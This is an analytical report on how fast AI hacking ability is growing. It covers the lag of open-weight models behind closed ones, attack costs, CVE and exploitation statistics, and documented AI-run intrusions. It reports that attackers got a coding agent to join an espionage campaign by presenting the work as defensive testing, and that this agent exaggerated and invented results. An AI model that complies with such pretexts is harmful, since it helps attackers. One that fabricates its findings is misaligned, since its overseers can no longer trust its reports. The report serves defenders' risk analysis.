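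The cause of the April jump also matters. If AI had done much of the research behind Mythos Preview, better models would speed up the work on their successors, and growth could keep accelerating. Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research. In an informal poll, its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company thought this would less than double its overall progress, partly because testing ideas also takes computing power. The evidence suggests that a feedback loop did not cause the jump, but it is less informative about later models, which people built with Mythos Preview's help.

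The main evidence for a faster trend comes from after the summer. Two companies produced the spring models, which AISI counts among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend in April, the old trend would have reached that level in about November, but GPT-6 Astra was already well past it in September. In December AISI described a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026".

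These results make it very unlikely that hacking ability has fallen back to the old trend. They don't show that the trend has become steeper, because a one-off jump followed by growth at the old speed would also have put the September models ahead of Mythos Preview. Telling the two apart would require measuring several later models on one unsaturated scale with the same large token budget. Until then, a somewhat faster trend seems more likely than a return to the eight-month doubling time, which even AISI's pre-Mythos data no longer supported.

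Some plans make sense whichever doubling time is right. Over two years, capability would grow eightfold with a doubling time of eight months, about 34-fold with 4.7 months, and about 300-fold with 2.9 months. That range is too wide to support a precise date. But even the slowest rate would lengthen a 14-hour horizon to 112 hours, or almost three working weeks, in the time a large organisation might need to replace an old system.

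### From test scores to expected harm

A bank can't tell from a longer time horizon how much money it is likely to lose. Researchers have tried to estimate such losses with risk models that use benchmark scores as an input. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that these models have to rely heavily on expert judgment at first, because AI-enabled attacks have few historical precedents. The US nuclear regulator uses expert estimates in a similar way to assess the risks of power plants.

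Murray and colleagues built nine risk models this way, in a project led by the research group SaferAI. They first used past cases and threat reports to estimate how much damage each kind of attack does without AI. They then ranked tasks by difficulty from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which uses real software flaws. For each task, estimators imagined attackers with an AI that could solve everything up to that level of difficulty, and estimated each factor in the expected loss, from the number of attackers to the damage per successful attack, with a range around each figure.

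A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and multiplied them together, using one expert's estimates at a time to keep each set of assumptions consistent. This produced a spread of possible annual losses for each kind of attack in three scenarios: without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the imagined AI improved, so the model's estimates are least certain for the future systems that a forecaster most wants to know about. The experts weren't equally good at judging their own uncertainty. Some gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's view, while others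 hardly widened theirs.

The language model that replaced experts in the other eight scenarios gave probability estimates within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These errors compound because the quantities are multiplied together to estimate the total loss. If the model's figures for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were each half the human ones, its loss estimate would be an eighth as large.

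The simulated experts also estimated that the AI of late 2025 reduced the expected loss from ransomware attacks on large companies, a strange result that matters for banks. This was partly because they expected AI tools to mislead or hinder attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original data did, which cut out rare, very large losses and lowered the average. The apparent fall in risk may therefore be an artefact of the method.

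The simulated experts saw a threshold for attacks on large infrastructure. They thought the AI of late 2025 gave no meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve both benchmarks could probably develop real ones. Exploit development has since been the area of clearest progress, so the late 2025 estimate is now too low. Extending the model to cover this progress would be difficult because Cybench is saturated and can no longer distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-6 Astra.

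Surveys skip the intermediate steps and ask people directly about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers collected in May and June 2026 from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure, so the figures cover accidents as well as hacking.

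There is no strong reason to trust the experts over the superforecasters here, or the reverse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions from 2022 whose outcomes were known by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But those predictions covered many subjects besides AI, and an event by 2050 is much harder to predict than one within three years.

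Past incidents also offer little help in estimating the probability of the most extreme outcomes. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as a blackout of about 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

Forecasts of ordinary cybercrime can at least start from a record of past losses. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert's forecast of future losses depended on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

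| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

If losses kept growing as they did from 2022 to 2025, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The experts' median forecast is lower, even with rapid AI progress, though they gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. They may expect defences to improve, or they may have been too cautious, as forecasters of AI capability have tended to be.

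The experts expected losses in 2031 to be only about 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. That gap is surprisingly small, given that AI in the rapid scenario can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, while in the slow one it is little more than a capable assistant. One likely reason is that many of the experts named deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, as a main driver of future losses, and a scammer who persuades a customer to send money doesn't need to break into the bank. The survey is therefore a better guide to everyday fraud than to a rare attack that stops a payment system.

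## How soon attackers obtain the same capability

A frontier model's hacking ability changes the risk to a bank or power company only once attackers can use a model that capable. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy with its cyber safeguards off, and OpenAI does not sell that version to the public. For the same test result, the number of new attackers in the expected-loss formula could be hardly any this year and thousands next year, depending on how fast attackers gain access to such models.

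### Three routes to a capable model

Attackers can download an open-weight model, misuse a commercial closed model or, if they work for a government, use a system the state has built for itself.

The availability lag is the time open-weight models take to match closed frontier models. Open weights give attackers the most freedom because, as AISI points out, a developer who has published a model can never withdraw it or ban its users. Police may also lose a source of evidence, because a company won't necessarily have a record of what a privately run model did. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* argues that the UK should clarify how its investigatory powers apply before criminal use becomes routine.

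Attackers can use a closed model's capability immediately if its safeguards fail. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly 30 organisations, including some in finance, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the agent's work because it exaggerated and invented results.

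Less skilled attackers have also used this route. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten violations of their usage rules. Both models date from late 2025, and safeguards may have improved since. For example, GPT-5.5's filters blocked every exploit on ExploitGym, though only against ordinary prompts.

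Few governments can build a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models, and conclude that other countries can't realistically keep up with the leaders. Public tests don't cover systems that a government keeps secret, which could be ahead of anything on sale. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) lists China and Russia among the states that increasingly use AI in their cyber activity. A country without a leading AI company can probably get a capable model most quickly by downloading one.

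### How far open-weight models are behind

In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The better of the two models it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On the narrow tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier at release. The headline range therefore understates DeepSeek's lag on whole attacks.

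AISI gives the results on The Last Ones less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The results also don't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long operation on track.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models trail frontier models in hacking ability by six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Lyptus Research, which measures time horizons, had earlier estimated a lag of 5.7 months for the older GLM-5, according to a summary on 4o4-ai.

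Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was behind both. CyberGym is saturated, so it makes the lag look too short.

The lag also grows between open-weight releases. Suppose an open-weight model released in June matches a closed model from February. The lag is four months at release, but if no better open-weight model has appeared by September, attackers who rely on open weights are seven months behind. The date the lag ends can also be unclear. In August Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, but by mid-October Epoch AI ranked it as the top open-weight model.

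Hacking may spread more slowly than other skills. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months on its index of general ability since January 2026, compared with six to seven months on its cyber index. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may help explain why another Chinese model was weak at exploits. If closed models refuse to build exploits, a developer who trains a model on their answers gets many examples of ordinary programming but very few of exploit development.

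### Kimi K3 and its successor

That model was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, assessed it together before Moonshot published the weights. They found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

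The gap was wider on exploits. Kimi K3 failed to use any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run its own code, while the leading American models did so with an average of 20. The Decoder reports overall scores, which include partial progress, of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the American models.

A lag in months can be a poor guide to a gap in skill. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3's average was close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, a model from February, so it was about five months behind. But the gap in skill was large because the spring models had made unusually large advances in those five months. The assessment was preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to a few evaluations, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone.

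The single completed run may matter more to an attacker than the average. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. The testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to get these results, but Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of the gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Moonshot released the model in October, four months after Mythos 5, and its weights in November. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held".

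*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed three of ten attempts on Doing Life, a small company network, and Mythos 5 completed two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither model got through the hardest range, Zero Energy, so their results there don't show which is more capable.

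Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, because three successes in ten could come from a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into a small network with basic protections on two ranges, so it is fairly safe to conclude that an open-weight model can now sometimes do this. It is less certain that Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Mythos 5.

### A calendar for the September models

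GPT-6 Astra reached a new level of cyber capability in September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would reach the same level between January and April 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months implies March or April, while the longer lag seen in 2025 would push the date to July. Martin reports that the NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier models in 2027.

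The same arithmetic can be applied to earlier capability levels. A closed model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, so an open-weight model should have done the same between August and November.

| Level | First closed model | Expected date at 4 to 7 months | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completing The Last Ones at least once | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | August to November 2026 | Kimi K3 did it in July 2026 |
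| Mythos 5's results on the newer ranges | Mythos 5, June 2026 | October 2026 to January 2027 | Kimi K3.1 Pro matched them in October 2026, with weights in November |
| Completing Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | January to April 2027 | Kimi K3.1 Pro failed |

Kimi K3 came out a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, less than four months after the announcement, and TechInformed confirms that it later published them. The first success therefore came slightly earlier than forecast, but Kimi K3 was not yet as skilled as Mythos Preview. Even the original checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed the range more often and averaged more steps. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos Preview by November at the latest, the end of the forecast period.

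Two cases are a small sample, and AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the spring's large jumps. Open-weight models have now roughly matched the spring models, but the September models made another jump. A developer might also keep its best model closed, which would suddenly increase the lag.

If open-weight models stay a constant four to seven months behind the best closed models, attackers' abilities will grow as fast as those of the closed models. If the closed models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the open models' horizon would double at the same rate and would always be between 36% and 55% as long. Defenders would have a few months' notice of each new level of capability, but they would face new levels as often as they would without the lag.

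### What an attack costs to run

Open-weight models are cheaper and harder to control. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a similar NCSC figure of about £65 for the best public model of early 2026. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so the actual cost of those attempts may differ.

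A low cost per attempt matters little if the attempt fails, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get far on The Last Ones. A better comparison uses tasks that both models solved every time. On these, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The largest savings are on work that a weaker model can already do reliably, which suits criminals who try simple attacks on many targets.

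Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* gives an average cost of about $42 per successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run through a paid online service. Failed runs cost money too. If they cost the same as successful ones, a success rate of three in ten would bring the price to $140 per break-in on Doing Life, which a criminal group could still easily afford. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3, another open model, turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

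Running the best open models privately is harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary desktop has. Most attackers would have to rent servers or pay for a hosted service, either of which might leave a trail. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's general performance within a year. The lag could therefore be longer than seven months for someone running the model at home.

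### What restricted release buys

In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing so that its partners could repair flaws before attackers had a model like Mythos Preview. AISI describes the availability lag more generally as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. Glasswing's partners had about three months before an open-weight model completed The Last Ones even once, and up to seven before one matched Mythos 5. That is enough time to repair a good deal of software and distribute the updates, but not to replace old industrial equipment.

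Rival companies shortened Anthropic's lead much more than open-weight models did. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on The Last Ones within about three weeks. But OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with filters, so its release did not give every customer that ability. One company's restraint delays attackers much more if its rivals have effective safeguards.

Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", arguing that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model and that the lone hacker could have done the same work with an open-weight model on a private computer. Uren therefore thinks governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and companies' systems, to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5. Uren wrote this in June, and a model that good was available to download by November.

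Uren's forecast was right, but the delay may still have been useful. Restriction can do little about attacks that use basic methods, because older and weaker models are good enough for those. It has more effect on attacks that still need a frontier model, such as those that depend on a new exploit for well-defended software. Kimi K3 failed to complete a single exploit in July, which is evidence that the delay was real for these harder attacks, at least until then.

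Riegler and colleagues take a middle position, calling restricted access "necessary but not sufficient". Experts can make up for a weaker model by building better software around it, so restricting one model delays unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

Restrictions can also hurt defenders. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. According to Riegler and colleagues, the US government lifted the order on 30 June, after American testers judged the models' safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

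Open-weight models carry no such risk of sudden withdrawal, and defenders use them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. They disagree partly because they have different defenders in mind. A technology company with its own AI engineers can start using a new model in days, while a small utility mostly has to wait for its suppliers.

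Limited-access programmes also favour large, well-staffed organisations. They cover only developers that choose to run them or that governments can reach. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks did not yet include open models.

### Chip controls

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. In principle, this should lengthen the lag. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. If capability depended only on spending, a developer with half the leaders' computing power would be about seven to 12 months behind.

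The measured lag is mostly shorter than that, and it shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 although export controls were in force. This suggests that the controls have not stopped Chinese developers from catching up, though the lag might have been shorter still without them. Capability also depends on more than spending. Axios reports that Chinese developers are fine-tuning (further training) their open-weight models for cyber tasks, which takes far less computing power than building new ones. Chip controls are therefore likely to delay the next large general model more than a specialised hacking version of an existing one. They have even less effect on the use of models whose weights are already public, because attackers outside China can run them on chips that the controls don't cover.

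## What records of vulnerabilities, repairs and attacks show

By November 2026 anyone could download a model with roughly the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. If such models are changing the risk to banks and utilities, counts of flaws, repairs and attacks should eventually reflect it. So far, the number of recorded flaws has risen greatly, exploitation has risen less, and investigators have found only a handful of attacks in which AI carried out much of the attack itself.

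### Twice as many recorded flaws

The standard count comes from the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own number. According to a German news article, KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security-data company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, already just over twice the 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

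Most of the growth came later in the year. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Forecasters did not expect this growth. Computer Weekly reported that FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, expected about 60,000 entries for the year and gave a 10% chance of more than 118,000. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported that the forecast rose to only about 66,000 in June. At the average pace up to mid-November, the year's total would be about 115,000, and the pace has been rising.

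AI is probably the main cause, but not the only one. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to AI-assisted searching. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that the organisations that assign CVE numbers have been clearing backlogs, developers publish more advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, and there is more software. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the count even if nobody looks harder for flaws.

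Epoch AI's count for 21 notable organisations is less affected by these problems, because it follows a fixed group and includes only flaws rated high or critical. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May. The spike coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to selected partners, though some of the increase may be due to the money that came with the model.

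Microsoft's monthly security releases grew even faster. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites figures from Talos, the threat-research unit of the network company Cisco. The releases covered an average of about 100 vulnerabilities a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. Because the releases deliver patches, the number of vulnerabilities they cover reflects repairs as much as danger.

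One update can repair many flaws in the same product, so a tenfold rise in flaws doesn't mean ten times as much work for a bank's IT staff. Help Net Security's June article advised organisations to plan around the number of different products they run. It forecast roughly double the work for teams that maintain code, but a steady load for teams that patch live systems. The article predates Microsoft's largest releases, and an update with more changes may also need more testing.

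### How many flaws attackers use

Most recorded vulnerabilities are never used in a known attack. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck, found 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. In November, according to KIberblick, VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4%.

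A steady share is less reassuring than it sounds, because

newly exploited flaws = exploited share × newly published flaws.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4% while the total number of flaws doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of newly exploited flaws also doubles, from 700 to 1,400. Defenders would have to pick these out from twice as many flaws that attackers ignore.

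The real increase was probably smaller, because the share has been falling. It peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025. In all of 2025, VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, equal to 1.8% of the number published. If 1.4% of the 100,222 entries for 2026 are exploited, that would be about 1,400 flaws, 59% more than in 2025.

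Even 1,400 may be too high. VulnCheck had counted 495 exploited flaws by the end of June, so reaching 1,400 by mid-November would take about 900 more in four and a half months, or 200 a month instead of 83. Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists of exploited flaws, including VulnCheck's, had only 674 for the first eight months. Probably the 1.4% is a first-half figure and the share has fallen since, because so many new entries were added. Otherwise, exploitation must have jumped sharply in the autumn.

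Other counts also show exploitation rising, but they disagree about how much.

| Source | Comparison | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garrity | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Talos, in Hinton | October 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google, in Greig | Monthly average, January to August 2026, with 2025 | Up about 80% | Up 67% |

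The last row is a calculation. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, and 127 in all of 2025. The 80% is calculated from Zero Day Clock's count of 57,883 flaws published in those eight months and CVE.ICU's total for 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%. That would fit Google's counts if about 71 of the 127 flaws came in the first eight months of 2025.

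By Google's measure, exploitation has nearly kept pace with disclosure. The difference from 2025 is far too large to be chance, but Google tracks far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck does, and it is unclear which set better represents the attacks that matter to a bank. Talos used the official US list, kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but that list has large gaps. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded attackers using 61 of the newly exploited flaws against its decoy systems, and only 12 of those flaws were on CISA's list.

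The exploited share also doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a given new flaw, because VulnCheck divides all newly exploited flaws, including old ones, by the flaws published in the same period. Of the 884 flaws that attackers started using in 2025, roughly 480 were published that year, which is about 1% of all flaws published in 2025. The rest, nearly half, were from earlier years. Zero Day Clock does not calculate this share, because growth in the number of organisations issuing CVE numbers inflates the count of published flaws but not the count of exploited ones.

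These figures don't measure damage, because each flaw counts once whether attackers used it on one website or to break into 500 companies. A third of the flaws in Garrity's analysis affected content management systems, the software behind many websites, and a large share of those were in WordPress add-ons. Google found that 14% of the exploited flaws in its data affected security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network. One flaw in remote-access equipment that many banks use could easily do more damage than a hundred flaws in website add-ons.

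Severity ratings only partly fill this gap. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. If the total doubles while the critical share halves, the number of critical flaws stays the same. But ratings depend heavily on who gives them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) mentions an analysis in which Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to prioritize flaws by evidence of exploitation, how exposed the affected system is and what its failure would cost the business.

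Attackers do not seem to favour flaws that AI found. Of the 1,061 that Garrity collected, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, which is almost the same as the share for all flaws. Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", but the analysis covers only the period up to June, when few outsiders could use a model as good as Mythos Preview.

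### How long the exposure window stays open

How long the exposure window lasts depends on how soon attackers start using a flaw and how soon each user installs the patch. Public evidence is much better on when attacks start than on when users install patches.

In Garrity's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An organisation that took 80 days to install a patch would have been too late for about half of the flaws that attackers used. For 23% of those flaws, the first evidence of exploitation dated from the day of publication or earlier, so even the fastest patching might not have helped.

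The median can fall even if attackers work no faster. When many more flaws are published, a larger share of those available to attackers are new, which lowers the typical age at exploitation. The quickest attacks have not become more common. Attackers used about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in Garrity's figures for 2025 and 196 for 2024.

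Individual cases can be far quicker than the median. In February 2026 an AI research agent built by Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust, a remote-access product for businesses. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week. Defenders had used AI to find the flaw, but attackers benefited from the announcement.

An even faster case occurred in healthcare in November. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. Attackers began exploiting five of its flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. Over 23 days, VulnCheck's decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses, so a few attackers can make many attempts. Baines does not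 attribute the attacks to AI. Because the targets were decoys, the case is evidence of speed but not of harm to patients. None of the program's flaws was on CISA's list.

Models could make such speed routine. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built Firefox exploits for roughly $1,000 each, and that they were ready before users received the updates. Users of software developed in public can therefore be exposed before they have an update to install.

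Users often have good reasons to install patches slowly, as Axios explains. IT teams often test a patch first to make sure it won't crash their systems, and many patches require them to take a system offline. Waiting protects a payment system from a faulty update but leaves it open to attack for longer. CISA now recommends patching within as little as three days when a flaw is especially risky, for example because attackers are already using it or can automate the attack.

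From January 2027, Anthropic will give developers 30 days instead of 90 to repair a high- or critical-severity flaw before disclosing it publicly, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Developers will have 45 days to repair less severe flaws. The deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting will remain seven days.

Anthropic's reason is that flaws no longer stay secret for as long. If one model can find a flaw, another increasingly can as well, and the company says it is seeing more such rediscoveries. Suppose there is a constant chance r that someone else finds a given flaw in any 30 days. Then

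chance of rediscovery within t days = 1 − (1 − r)^(t/30).

If r is 5%, the chance over 90 days is 14%. If r is 20%, the chance is 49%, and shortening the deadline to 30 days lowers it to 20%. These values of r are invented, but they show why a deadline that was reasonable when only people searched for flaws can become dangerous once models search for them too.

A short deadline helps only if developers can meet it. Otherwise, users and attackers both learn of a flaw before it can be repaired. Anthropic accepts that some flaws in critical infrastructure can't be repaired in 30 or 45 days, and will agree separate timetables for those. This is sensible, but other people will still have the most time to find the flaws that take longest to repair.

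### The backlog of flaws that AI has found

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
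| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and most of the candidate flaws had not yet been reported. Anthropic says that human review is the bottleneck, and that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they lack the capacity to report. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without outside review and may include false alarms.

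VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher, counting only 217 fixes against all 37,966 findings. It reports that between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes.

KIberblick checked both sets of numbers. The 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released patch, even if the maintainers never replied to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repair. It also makes little sense to expect fixes for candidates that nobody has reported yet. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has a product to advertise. But even by the larger count, more than 4,400 reported findings have no known patch.

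Some of these reports were only weeks old. The public ledger grew from 2,736 individual entries on 8 September to 7,349 in early November, so a low share of fixes by then was to be expected. Age does not fully explain the low share, because even if all 629 patches had been for flaws already listed on 8 September, more than three-quarters of those flaws would have had no recorded patch eight weeks later. Anthropic also had high- and critical-severity findings that were past its own 90-day deadline, and gave the maintainers another 30 days.

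The number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,650 in the same eight weeks. VulnCheck sees this as a sign that other people find and repair flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That fits Anthropic's statement about rediscovery, but the rise was so sudden that it probably also reflects a change in how carefully Anthropic looked for duplicates. Duplicates are partly good news, because someone may have already repaired the flaw.

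Anthropic's ledger covers only open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. It leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products. Microsoft's September and October releases alone addressed 2,390 vulnerabilities, almost four times the number of patches in the ledger. A company with paid engineers can evidently fix far more vulnerabilities than a volunteer project can. Banks and utilities depend on both commercial and open-source software, because commercial products contain a lot of open-source code.

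Better checking can raise the repair rate. KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search, says that maintainers have repaired 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects. Its staff verify every finding and attach a demonstration before sending it. This takes time for each flaw, so the method can't easily cover tens of thousands. A patch also protects only the users who install it, and Anthropic acknowledges that users may not have done so.

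### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

The best-documented case is still the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the company's coding agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attackers got the agent to take part by presenting the work as defensive testing. It then searched for weaknesses, broke in, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data.

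People built the system that directed the agent, stepped in at a few decision points and checked its results. The known harm was a few successful intrusions and data theft. Independent analysts noted that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The attack differed from earlier ones in how much the attackers could do at once.

That kind of automation can increase the number of attacks even when it doesn't make each one better. If AI does 80% of the work on each operation, the same staff can in principle run five times as many, and at 90%, ten times as many. This raises the number of attempts per attacker in the expected-loss formula. The actual gain was probably smaller, because staff had to spend time checking the agent's false claims. Newer models complete long attacks far more reliably, so this limit has probably weakened since 2025.

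The lone hacker Uren described carried out more confirmed break-ins with less backing. The hacker averaged over 70 sessions with the two models for each of the 14 known victims, which suggests the hacker was still steering the models closely rather than giving them a target and waiting for the result.

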